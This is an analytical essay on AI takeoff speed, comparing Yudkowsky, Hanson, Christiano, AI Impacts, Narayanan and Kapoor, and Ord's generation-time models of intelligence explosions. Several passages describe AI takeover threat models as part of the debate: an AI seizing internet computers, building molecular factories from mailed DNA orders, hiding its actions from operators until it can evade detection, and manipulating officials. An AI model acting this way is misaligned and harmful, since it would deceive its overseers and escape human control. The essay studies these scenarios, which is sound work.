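Yudkowsky thought that an intelligence explosion could start with a machine well below the level of Good's ultraintelligent machine, because natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or understanding. But natural selection used brute force, and by one estimate went through between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms. An AI less clever than a computer scientist might still succeed by trying many more ideas, provided that it searched much more efficiently than evolution.

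His median guess was that takeoff needs much more than an improved compiler, but significantly less than a "fast parallel von Neumann", an AI as good at computer science as the mathematician John von Neumann and able to work faster and on more things at once. He wrote that any one system with a new combination of intelligence and computing power has well below a 50% chance of taking off. Over enough decades, the chance that at least one system takes off is much higher.

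He also described a possibility that favors the other side. Mice would probably do no better than chance at redesigning mice. If AI is like that, a system can't contribute much to its own improvement until it is about as good at computer science as people are. People would therefore have to build a long series of useful versions before the takeoff, which the threshold reading allows.

### Spare computers, copies and speed

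Yudkowsky placed more weight on software than on hardware, partly because software is quicker to change. If a system can reinvest its gains, multiplying its ability by 1.001 every hour will multiply it by about 6,300 in a year, which is better than an investment that takes a year to multiply it by 100. An AI should therefore rewrite its algorithms, and perhaps rent more computers, long before it considers building a chip factory.

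Better software and more hardware also make each other more valuable. An innovation that costs $1 million and makes everything 1% more efficient is a bad purchase for a $10 million company but an excellent one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, someone might set off an intelligence explosion just by running a promising program on far more computers, as Fermi's team brought the pile to its threshold by adding more of the same bricks.

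Seven billion people with 100 billion neurons each, 1,000 connections per neuron and about 100 signals a second come to roughly 10²⁶ operations a second. Yudkowsky thought this figure greatly overstated the computing power needed to compete with the rest of humanity, because most people aren't scientists, most scientists aren't working on AI, and all of them need sleep and years of schooling. After these deductions, he suspected that the real total was "within easy range of what a moderately well-funded project could simply buy".

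One of Yudkowsky's examples was the 1999 chess match between Garry Kasparov and "The World". More than fifty thousand people took part over the internet, with about five thousand voting on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky argued that if the World Team had been AIs, the best player could have copied its skill to all the others. The example is a little weaker than it looks because Kasparov had been reading the other side's online discussions, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in a footnote.

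One objection about speed is that the first AI might already be using most of the available computers, leaving no spare capacity to expand into. Yudkowsky thought this possible but expected such a system to have especially inefficient algorithms, and therefore more to gain from improving them. The objection applies better to present-day AI than to his moderately funded project, since training a leading model takes an enormous number of computers. Once training ends, though, the same computers can run many copies of the new model, so each version comes with some spare capacity.

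The other objection is that faster thinking helps little without faster experiments. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly still be waiting for telescope time. Yudkowsky replied that most laboratories close overnight, which suggests that people, not equipment, are the bottleneck. He accepted that slow equipment could still slow an intelligence explosion, as delayed neutrons slowed the reaction in Fermi's pile.

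### Would it stop at human level?

There is no obvious reason why improvement should become harder at the level people happen to have reached. The birth canal limits the size of human heads, and human neurons recover slowly between signals, but neither limit applies to a computer. Yudkowsky also thought that people were badly designed for thinking, citing the fact that most of us can't multiply two three-digit numbers in our heads. These are good reasons to think a higher level is possible, but weaker evidence that a system at our level could get there by itself.

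The system also has to keep improving itself. The usual argument is that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more intelligence, so an AI with almost any goal would want to improve itself. Salib (2026) disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, arguing that a more capable version might not share the original's goals and might threaten it, the same worry people have about building AI. Turchin and Denkenberger list a similar "parent-child problem" among the difficulties of self-improvement. But an AI might work on improving itself because a company had assigned it the job, without wanting anything for itself.

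At the end of Yudkowsky's story, the AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build molecular factories. He argued that if thinking alone could solve protein structure prediction, nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter". In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem for single proteins. It was a specialised program that did not improve itself, and no molecular factories have followed. A superintelligence might still manage to design one, which is harder than predicting the shape of a protein. But the step Yudkowsky treated as decisive turned out to be an ordinary, though very impressive, scientific advance.

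### What the 2025 book keeps

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and on its website. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they still use the comparisons with a nuclear threshold and with apes, and they still think a very fast takeoff is "decently likely". But they now count AI that builds better AI as only one of perhaps a dozen things that could push a system past a critical threshold, along with others such as better long-term memory and the ability to keep learning.

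Yudkowsky and Soares no longer need any of this for their main conclusion. "Thresholds don't matter all that much, in the end", they write, because their argument that superintelligence would kill everyone requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses us, even if that happens slowly, over many versions. But they use the possibility of a threshold as a reason to act early. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* warns that AI could get out of control once it can automate all of AI research, and that this might happen quietly inside a laboratory. Lawfare's review of their book lists what will happen before the first superhuman system among the questions they leave unsettled.

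The comparison with apes has also changed. In 2013, Yudkowsky said we could learn very little from the fourfold difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees, because most of the difference between the two was almost certainly in the algorithms. The website puts more weight on size, describing our brains as a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware. It suggests that a model three or four times larger might be enough, but immediately adds "Or maybe not!"

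AI has already had several chances to cross a threshold of that kind. By the website's own figures, OpenAI's models grew from 1.5 billion adjustable numbers in GPT-2 to an unofficially estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, which is about five fourfold increases. Each increase brought new abilities, but none led to a takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares can correctly reply that nobody knows where the threshold is, but this makes their version much harder to test than the forecasts of 2001.

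### Can a model rewrite its own weights?

Most of what a present-day model can do lies in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts automatically. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the Alignment Forum, says that neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves than a system designed for the purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares supply part of the reason when they say on their book's website that experts do not understand what is going on inside AIs.

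A model that inspected its own weights would therefore face much the same problem as its makers. It might learn to make some useful edits, as people already can. But it couldn't simply read through itself looking for inefficient passages, which is roughly what Yudkowsky imagined in 2000.

A first system can work on the programs that train models, which are ordinary readable code, and on the training material and the surrounding software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) groups these changes together as a software feedback loop, which can run without new chips. Changes to the surrounding software take effect at once, but a better training method has no effect until somebody runs the training. Training a leading model takes a long time and a great many computers, so much of the loop is slow. The training also produces a new model, as in I. J. Good's version of the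 argument, in which machines design better machines.

According to Yang's thesis defence slides, a continually self-improving model would have to add knowledge to its weights without forgetting what it already knows, learn more from its own training signals than it could from people's, and design its own learning algorithm. In January, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reported that Google was exploring whether models could keep learning after training. By June, Anthropic thought AI would soon be able to advance itself without human involvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

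A model that learns from its own output could also get worse, if it learns its own mistakes. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as another threshold problem, and tries to define what capacity for self-reference a system needs for its improvements to compound rather than degenerate.

*Foom & Doom 1*, a recent defence of the "brain in a box in a basement", predicts a different kind of AI. It argues that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that the human brain proves such a thing can exist. An AI built on it would need "frighteningly little training compute". Retraining would then be quick and inexpensive, and a modest project could have computers to spare. This would fix the weakest part of the argument based on today's models, but the first-version claim would then depend, as it did in 2001, on an invention that nobody has made.

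## Why do others expect many versions and many developers?

The economist Robin Hanson opened his debate with Yudkowsky in November 2008 with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, that has found a set of tools that improve one another. Tool A helps its engineers improve tool B, B helps them improve C, and C helps them improve A. The company plans to keep the main improvements to itself and repeat this cycle until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most of the world's industries. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the blog posts, in which Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

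UberTool's plan is roughly the first-version claim without the AI. Hanson thought such loops existed and contributed to ordinary economic growth, and that a set of tools occasionally improves very fast for a while when conditions happen to be especially favourable. These "storms" usually end quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to change the world's economic growth rate substantially.

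Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would need something on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and that farming was too low a standard. If an invention looked much bigger than farming, he saw no reason to expect a smaller effect. The question is then whether self-improving AI belongs on that list, and nobody can learn much about that from three or four past cases.

### Engelbart's loop

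Hanson thought the closest real example of an UberTool was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a working mouse, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. He had seen what computers would be good for long before most people did, and his team spent years building tools to help it build better tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools.

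Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He thought much the same about AI. In a later post in the debate, he praised Cyc, a project in which Lenat, the creator of Eurisko, had people enter common-sense knowledge by hand. If a mind consists mostly of accumulated content, a clever design won't put a small project very far ahead of everyone else.

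Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. He cared about how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, which he called "recursivity", and how much each win helps with the next. He believed this explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart didn't. A mouse saves an engineer some time but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that rewrites its algorithms changes the system doing the rewriting. Hanson answered that he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

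Engelbart is only one case, and he never suggested that his team would take over anything. Still, he had the right idea and a head start of many years, and presumably his k was well below 1.

Later developments partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Present-day language models learn from an enormous quantity of text, accumulated content that took many people a very long time to write. But nobody had to enter it by hand, as people did for Cyc. A fairly simple general method extracts what it needs, and one company can gather most of the text once it exists. Yudkowsky remarked in 2021 that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. He had a point about the simplicity of the design, but not about a small team building it in a basement.

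### What rivals can copy

Hanson also asked what makes the best competitor in any field much better than the second best. He compiled a list of factors, using ordinary products such as lawnmowers and cell phones as examples. A few matter most here:

- When quality depends on a few crucial choices, competitors' results vary widely. When it depends on many small choices, they end up closer together.
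- When information leaks, rivals copy the leader.
- When firms share standards, they can make better use of whatever leaks.
- When firms buy inputs from one another, the winner's gains are partly its suppliers' gains.

On Hanson's account, the earliest form of life could wipe out every trace of its competitors because they had no way to copy it. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, and he thought this was mainly because information about them leaked more easily. He expected information about the next great innovation to leak too.

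Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some that work in the other direction. Projects with very different designs would differ more in their results and would presumably find it harder to use one another's tricks. AI projects with conflicting values, each hoping to reach the "Holy Grail" first, also have less reason to share than Engelbart had when he shared the mouse with fellow scientists. Rivals can normally all use the same good design, but they can't all use the same computers. An AI that seized the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs.

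The weakest point in Hanson's case is probably that copying takes time. If a rival needs six months to work out what the leader did, the leader keeps a six-month lead. That is a small advantage in an industry that changes every few years, but it could be decisive if the leading system improves every few days. The argument is also a better reason to expect many developers than to expect many versions. Perfect copying would prevent any one project from getting far ahead, but twenty projects could still copy the same sudden breakthrough.

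### The slightly worse version

Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander says this makes Hanson's position look less relevant now, because machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. According to Alexander, Paul Christiano took over the argument for gradual change, and his version doesn't depend on what kind of AI comes first.

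Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, because it is easier to work out how to do something slightly worse. That AI would bring economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker ones had already transformed, whereas on the fast view they arrive in a world much like that of 2018.

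Investors' incentives make this argument more persuasive. Suppose a developer can raise a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could almost certainly have raised half as much, trained a less powerful AI that could still transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. One system could leap far ahead of everything before it only if every investor had missed that opportunity.

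In a passage-by-passage response to the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky agreed that inventions have precursors but denied that the precursors have to be nearly as useful. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none flew 80% as well. A year before Bitcoin, no one was running a cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added only a little to existing AI techniques and still broke the trend in computer Go.

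These examples are real, but most come from fields where few people were trying and little money was at stake. In 2007, for example, hardly anybody was trying to build even a slightly worse version of Bitcoin. Christiano's argument depends on there being many well-funded developers who know roughly what they are trying to build, and AI is much closer to that condition than early aviation was.

Yudkowsky's other objection is harder to answer, because it applies even if ability grows smoothly. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave, since its operators would probably catch it. A slightly more capable AI that can hide everything has no such reason, and so would act very differently. AI could therefore develop in stages and still give people less warning than they expect.

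The two men also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that multipliers of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to very different results, and that the mediocre stage might last a month, or perhaps an hour. As the earlier arithmetic showed, that difference takes hundreds of rounds to become dramatic, so both could be right about the order of events and still disagree about the timing. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) treats the sudden arrival of general AI and a later explosion as separate hypotheses. People often conflate them, but a sudden breakthrough could happen without much following from it.

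Another reply comes from *Foom & Doom 1*, which says that many researchers now find the sudden-takeoff view almost comical. People who expect smooth progress tend to say that if one ingredient offers huge, easy gains, something else will hold AI back. *Foom & Doom 1* answers that they can't say this about every ingredient. For progress to stay smooth, at least one bottleneck has to be slow to remove. That is a fair point, and it makes the staged view more definite, because its supporters should be able to name the bottleneck. Computing power is an obvious candidate for today's models, but it might not be one for the undiscovered and very efficient kind of AI that *Foom & Doom 1* predicts.

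### Why "slow" is still very fast

Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, because output at least doubles over any four years that include a one-year doubling, provided the economy doesn't shrink in the other three years.

World output normally grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. So even in the "slow" scenario, the world economy grows about six times as fast as usual for four years before the one-year doubling.

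Tom Davidson, whose model is described in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman systems within another year. The article compares this change to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Christiano thought takeoff might be even faster than this, and told Alexander that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

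Yudkowsky had a different objection, that the test measures the economy. He expected regulation and bureaucracy to hold growth at roughly 5% a year until an AI could bypass them, at which point everyone would die. A doubling of output could then come after the crucial system or not at all, even if many useful versions had come before it. This criticism of the measurement seems right. If AI improved in forty even steps while governments kept it out of most industries, that would be staged development by any sensible definition, but Christiano's test could still classify it as fast.

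### The apes again

The jump from apes to humans is the best historical case against Christiano's view. He replied that chimpanzees are nearly useless at building technology because evolution never selected them for it. Evolution changes an animal gradually in the respects it selects for, but other abilities can improve suddenly as a side effect. AI developers, however, try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve more steadily.

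Yudkowsky replied that the reason for the jump matters less than whether such a jump is possible, and it was. If a small change in design can bring that much general ability, AI researchers might find such a change too, whether or not they are looking for it.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo examined Christiano's answer at length. He called the arguments on the subject speculative and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* supports Christiano's answer, arguing that the jump in human abilities happened for reasons specific to evolution.

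Christiano accepted that his answer works a bit less well for differences between people. John von Neumann was far better at mathematics and technology than other people, though his brain was about the same size. Evolution also came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than it did in chimpanzees.

His argument also applies only to abilities that developers are trying to produce. Developers measure and sell programming skill, so by his reasoning it should improve fairly smoothly. But nobody sells the ability to deceive an operator, and if that ability arises as a by-product, it could appear abruptly, as the capacity for spaceflight did in apes.

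### How often has technology jumped?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tried to answer part of this question by counting sudden leaps in past technologies. The researchers chose technologies that seemed likely to have made such leaps, gathered historical data on each and estimated its rate of progress. They then compared each new record with what the earlier rate would have predicted.

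Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress has been running at two units a year. A new record of 800 is an advance of 200 units, which would have taken 100 years at that rate. Because it took only five, the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts called a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything bigger large. It called a discontinuity "robust" if, in its judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it.

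The study covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and fifteen had a large one. Of the 88 jumps, only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from just ten events. The biggest jumps included nuclear weapons, which delivered about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which delivered 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a message across the ocean. By contrast, chess programs had no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018. The error rate in image recognition didn't have one either when AlexNet, the neural network that helped to start the modern AI boom, appeared in 2012.

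In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts says that no argument has convinced it to expect a large jump in AI above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies", though it considers the question open. But how low the rate is depends on how one asks:

- About 32% of the trends had a large, robust jump at some point.
- The average trend had 0.001 of them a year, which comes to about a 2% chance over twenty years.
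- About 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. If each of forty successive AI models set a new record and carried that chance independently, there would be a 43% chance of at least one.

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these figures are best read as loose upper bounds. Even so, 2% and 43% are both reasonable readings of the same data, and someone could choose whichever supports their conclusion.

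Measuring jumps in years of progress also causes a problem in fast-moving fields. If some measure of AI ability doubles every year, a new system 500 times better than the last is only about nine years ahead of the trend. Everyone would notice the jump, but it would not count as even a moderate discontinuity. A large one would require an improvement by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, roughly a one followed by thirty zeros. The study can therefore find few jumps in a technology that is changing very quickly.

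Whether growth seems to jump also depends on the curve one expects it to follow. British warships seem to have jumped in size many times between 1637 and 1876 if one expects steady or exponential growth. On a hyperbola, which heads towards a finite-time singularity, each of those jumps is less than ten years ahead of the trend, so someone who already expected such growth would have seen hardly any surprises. The SS *Great Eastern*, a huge passenger ship, goes from about 400 years ahead of the trend to 11 or 13.

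One pattern in the AI Impacts data does support Christiano. AI Impacts sorted its trends by how closely they matched what people were trying to achieve. Sixteen tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, and eleven of those had a large jump. Six tracked something close to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day, and none of those had a large jump. Nuclear weapons fit the pattern, since they were an enormous leap in energy per weight but not clearly an advance in cost-effectiveness. Six trends is a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if steady effort produces steady progress.

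None of the 38 trends tracks a technology that did its own research. The base rate is a reason to doubt that a team will stumble on a 7,000-year advance in AI before anyone finds a 50-year one, so it counts against the switch-on reading. It provides very little evidence about the seed reading, which needs only small improvements in quick succession.

### Capable, but not yet in use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think people worry too much about how fast capability grows. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI would transform the economy and society on "the timescale of decades", because methods, applications and adoption each advance at their own speed. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes how researchers invent a way of training models, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt them,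 and eventually organisations, laws and habits adapt. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate the stages with language models, then an AI code editor, then individuals creating simple apps, and finally "extreme personalization".

The two returned to the subject in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, where they distinguished deployment from diffusion. A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even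 though everyone involved knows the drawbacks.

If this is right, a very capable first version would not by itself be a Singularity in Vinge's sense, which is a change in the world, because organisations would take years to adopt it. The pair reject the threshold reading outright in *AGI is not a milestone*, where they argue that no capability threshold has any particular significance and that AGI would have no immediate impact on the world.

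The main reply comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, and that the resulting models will be so capable that any list of things AI can't do will be irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are largely outside the AI system, so a better technical design can't remove them.

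That answer is convincing for hospitals and airports but much less convincing for an AI company. The figures on doctors and ChatGPT users concern customers who are free to ignore a product. A developer that uses its own model to design the next one needs no outside customers, and its engineers can try a new training method without a regulator's approval. Slow adoption elsewhere slows that loop only by limiting the company's income. It could also make the outcome more abrupt for everyone else, as long gaps between releases would. Such an outcome is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to Christiano's, although Narayanan and Kapoor's views are the furthest from Yudkowsky's of anyone discussed here.

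*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but objects to the inference that AI must therefore be continuous with past technologies. Slow adoption in the early years is compatible with either view.

Institutions can also hold back only an AI that needs their permission. An AI that could break into computers or manipulate officials wouldn't have to wait for laws and habits to change. Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends on their belief that people can control advanced AI without first giving it the right values, and that doing so isn't particularly hard. In 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that achieving recursive self-improvement would make this more likely.

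## How much depends on the time between versions?

Yudkowsky thought the stage in which AI is mediocre at improving itself might last a month, or perhaps an hour. Either way, the same versions could appear in the same order, and only the time each took to help produce the next would differ. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this interval the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he argues that people who model such explosions have neglected it, although it affects the shape of the growth more than the size of each improvement does.

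### If improvement were continuous

Most of these models begin with one equation:

dA/dt = kAᵖ

Here A measures AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant that sets the pace (unrelated to the k of chain reactions). The exponent p is how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. At p = 0 there is no feedback, and A rises by the same amount every year. Doubling capability doubles the growth rate at p = 1 and quadruples it at p = 2.

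When p is 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. When p is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the doubling times add up to a finite total. For example, if p is 2, k is 1 per year and A starts at 1, a small increase dA takes dA/A² years, and adding up these times from 1 to A gives t = 1 − 1/A years. A therefore reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine and 8 after ten and a half, and it passes every finite level before the year is over.

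An exponent of 2 is far higher than a singularity requires, as the roboticist Hans Moravec found in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). With the same starting values, the singularity arrives in ten years if the exponent is 1.1 and in a hundred years if it is 1.01. It comes later as the exponent falls towards 1, and disappears only when the exponent reaches 1.

Recent models take p from the economics of research, where two effects slow progress. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output because they duplicate one another's work, and new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. In the usual equation, dA/dt is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is research labour, λ (at most 1) accounts for duplication, and β accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

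Now suppose that AI running on a fixed stock of computers does all the research, and let A be the efficiency of its software. Doubling A doubles the number of artificial researchers the computers can run, so L is proportional to A. Substituting A for L gives p = 1 + λ − β, and there is a singularity whenever λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, p is 1.2. Much of the argument over returns to research is about whether λ is larger than β.

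The equation gives exponential growth at exactly p = 1 and a singularity at any higher p, but other formulas allow growth in between. Moravec tried making the speed of growth A × (1 + log A), which rises only slightly faster than A. Starting from 1, capability reaches about 5.6 after one unit of time, 595 after two and 194 million after three, but it never becomes infinite. If the factor in brackets is squared, capability becomes infinite after a single unit of time.

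The futurist Ray Kurzweil, a leading populariser of the Singularity, thought this in-between kind of growth more plausible than growth to infinity. Ord notes that Kurzweil could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. In-between growth could occur if each artificial researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of them rose, in proportion to the logarithm of that number. But few conditions would produce such growth, and a small amount of duplicated work could slow it to below the in-between range. If the continuous equations were all we considered, the in-between cases would matter little.

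### One version at a time

The continuous equation assumes that every improvement, however small, goes straight back into research. That is a reasonable approximation for some feedback loops. If a microphone picks up a loudspeaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, usually too short to notice. In AI development, a step can take months, and a half-trained model does not do half as much research on its successor as a finished one would.

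Ord therefore replaces the smooth curve with two lists. One gives the capability of each version, and the other gives the generation times T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, where Tₙ is the time it takes to go round the loop for the nth time. He then proves that capability has a finite-time singularity if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- Capability passes every finite level, given enough versions.

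Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times have no finite total, developers will have completed only a finite number of versions by any given date. Each version added a finite amount of capability, so capability is still finite on that date. If capability never passes some ceiling, it can't pass every level by any date, however many versions there are.

They are also sufficient. If the generation times add up to, say, 24 months, every version in the infinite list is complete before the 24 months end. Whatever level you choose, some version exceeds it, and that version arrives within that time.

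To meet the first condition, generation times have to approach zero quickly enough. Suppose the first version takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4, and so on, so that version n takes 12/n months. After ten years there would have been more than 12,000 versions, and the latest would have taken about 42 minutes. But the total time grows without limit as versions are added, so this series never produces a singularity.

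Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord gives two extreme cases. In the first, the generation times fall as 1/n, as above, and there is no singularity even though each version multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value. In the second, the generation times fall very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and there is a singularity even though the nth version adds only 1/n to capability.

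If both cases start at a capability of 1 with a first generation of 12 months, each has had four new versions after 25 months. The case with a singularity ahead has reached a capability of about 3.1, and its singularity is a century away. The case without one has gone from 1 to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits. Anybody living through both would be much more alarmed by the second, even though it has no mathematical singularity.

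### Three schedules

Three less extreme examples show how the generation time affects the growth of capability. In the first, every version is twice as capable as the last, and the generation times are 12 months, 6, 3 and so on, which add up to 24 months. The second is the same except that no generation can take less than one month. The third has a fixed generation time of six months, but each version's capability is A + A², where A is the capability of the previous version. The table gives the capability of the latest completed version.

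| Month | Halving times | Halving times, one-month floor | Fixed six months, A + A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 18 | 4 | 4 | 42 |
| 24 | no finite value | 32 | 1,806 |
| 30 | – | 2,048 | 3,263,442 |
| 36 | – | 131,072 | about 10.7 trillion |

The halving series is a version of Ord's simplification of an idea from 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every so often, and the researchers responsible are programs running on those computers. Each doubling then also doubles the speed of the researchers and halves the wait for the next one. In the table's version, the tenth generation takes 17 hours, the twentieth a minute and the thirtieth about a seventeenth of a second. No one expects a laboratory to design, build and install a new kind of chip that quickly, and the series would still have infinitely many generations left.

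The original model, from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is more complicated. In it, a community of human and artificial computer scientists reduces the cost of computing. The cost halves every four years with only the humans at work, and every two years when there are as many artificial scientists as human ones. Spending money adds more artificial scientists, who make the next ones cheaper.

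He calculated that this community would become infinite after about four and a half years at a high rate of spending, 11 years at a tenth of that rate and 21.5 years at a hundredth. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait for the singularity less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback. He didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down, and he relied only on growth by a factor of at least 100.

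With the one-month floor, there is no singularity. The first four generations take 22.5 months and are identical to those in the halving series. The fifth would take about three weeks without the floor, but it and every later generation take a month. Capability then doubles monthly, which is ordinary exponential growth, though still a 4,096-fold increase every year. After three years capability reaches 131,072, compared with 8 if every generation had taken 12 months.

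The fixed six-month cycle has no singularity either, because its generation times never shrink, but it still grows much faster than exponentially. It stays ahead of the halving series until about 11 days before that series becomes infinite, and after three years it is far ahead of the series with the floor.

The continuous equation is badly wrong for this third schedule. With p = 2 and the same pace, it puts the singularity at month six, when the first new version has only just reached 2. The effect is milder for a bank account at 100% annual interest, which doubles in a year if the bank pays interest once and grows about 2.72-fold if the bank pays it continuously. How often gains are reinvested makes a modest difference to exponential growth, but with faster growth it can change the result at a given time from 2 to infinity.

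The third schedule also shows why generation time is not the same as doubling time. Every generation takes six months, but the doubling time, averaged over each generation, falls from 6 months to about 3.8, 2.1 and 1.1. Extending this roughly halving series would give a wrong date for the singularity, because the generation time is not shrinking.

### A few versions may be enough

The theorem implies that no finite number of versions can produce a mathematical singularity, so the first version can't produce one on its own. It doesn't support the first-version claim in its most literal form, but it doesn't weaken the claim much either, because a Singularity in Vinge's sense doesn't require infinite growth.

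Four new versions produced an 1,806-fold increase in the example. That number means little without knowing what A measures, but Solomonoff illustrated the effect of a smaller increase. He suggested that if the scientific community were 100 times as large, people might have to absorb a century's discoveries in a single year. His examples from the previous century included relativity, cars, aeroplanes, large rockets, nuclear weapons and computers.

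A model that wrongly predicts infinite capability can also be right about the growth that comes before it. In the halving series, capability passes 1,000 with 17 hours to go. If something then stopped the process, the equation would have correctly described a thousandfold rise and failed only for the last 17 hours. Ord defends the use of such models because a hyperbola might fit for only a short time but over a very large range of capability.

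More importantly, the two views can share the same mathematics. The theorem applies equally to a seed AI that rewrites itself and a company that uses each model to help train the next, because both processes are loops. They differ in how long each loop takes. Yudkowsky's 1999 timeline allows an hour between the start of the complete rewrite and control of a nanotechnology laboratory, so any generations in between would have to take minutes. If each generation took six months, the same sequence of improvements would be staged development.

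### Where the generation time stops falling

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that might improve AI differ enormously in length. Designing a replacement for the most advanced machines that print computer chips takes decades. Designing a better way to do pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. An AI might take only seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that surrounds it and gives it tools.

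The shortest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. A fixed model that kept redesigning its own scaffold would probably find some real improvements and then run out of them, much as Yampolskiy's self-applied program does. To keep improving, it would need a better model, which requires a slower loop. This is a serious difficulty for any scenario that takes a few hours, because either the fast loops would have to be enough on their own or the system would have to find a way to speed up the slow ones. For present-day models, the most obvious obstacle is the time a training run takes.

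If there is a floor on the generation time, and each version improves on the last by a roughly constant percentage, an intelligence explosion would go through four phases:

1. Capability grows exponentially at the speed of human research.
2. AI takes over more and more of the research, and the generation time falls towards what machines can manage. The growth rate rises throughout this phase, so growth is super-exponential.
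3. AI does all the research, but the generation time has stopped falling. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. Capability approaches some limit, and growth slows down and levels off.

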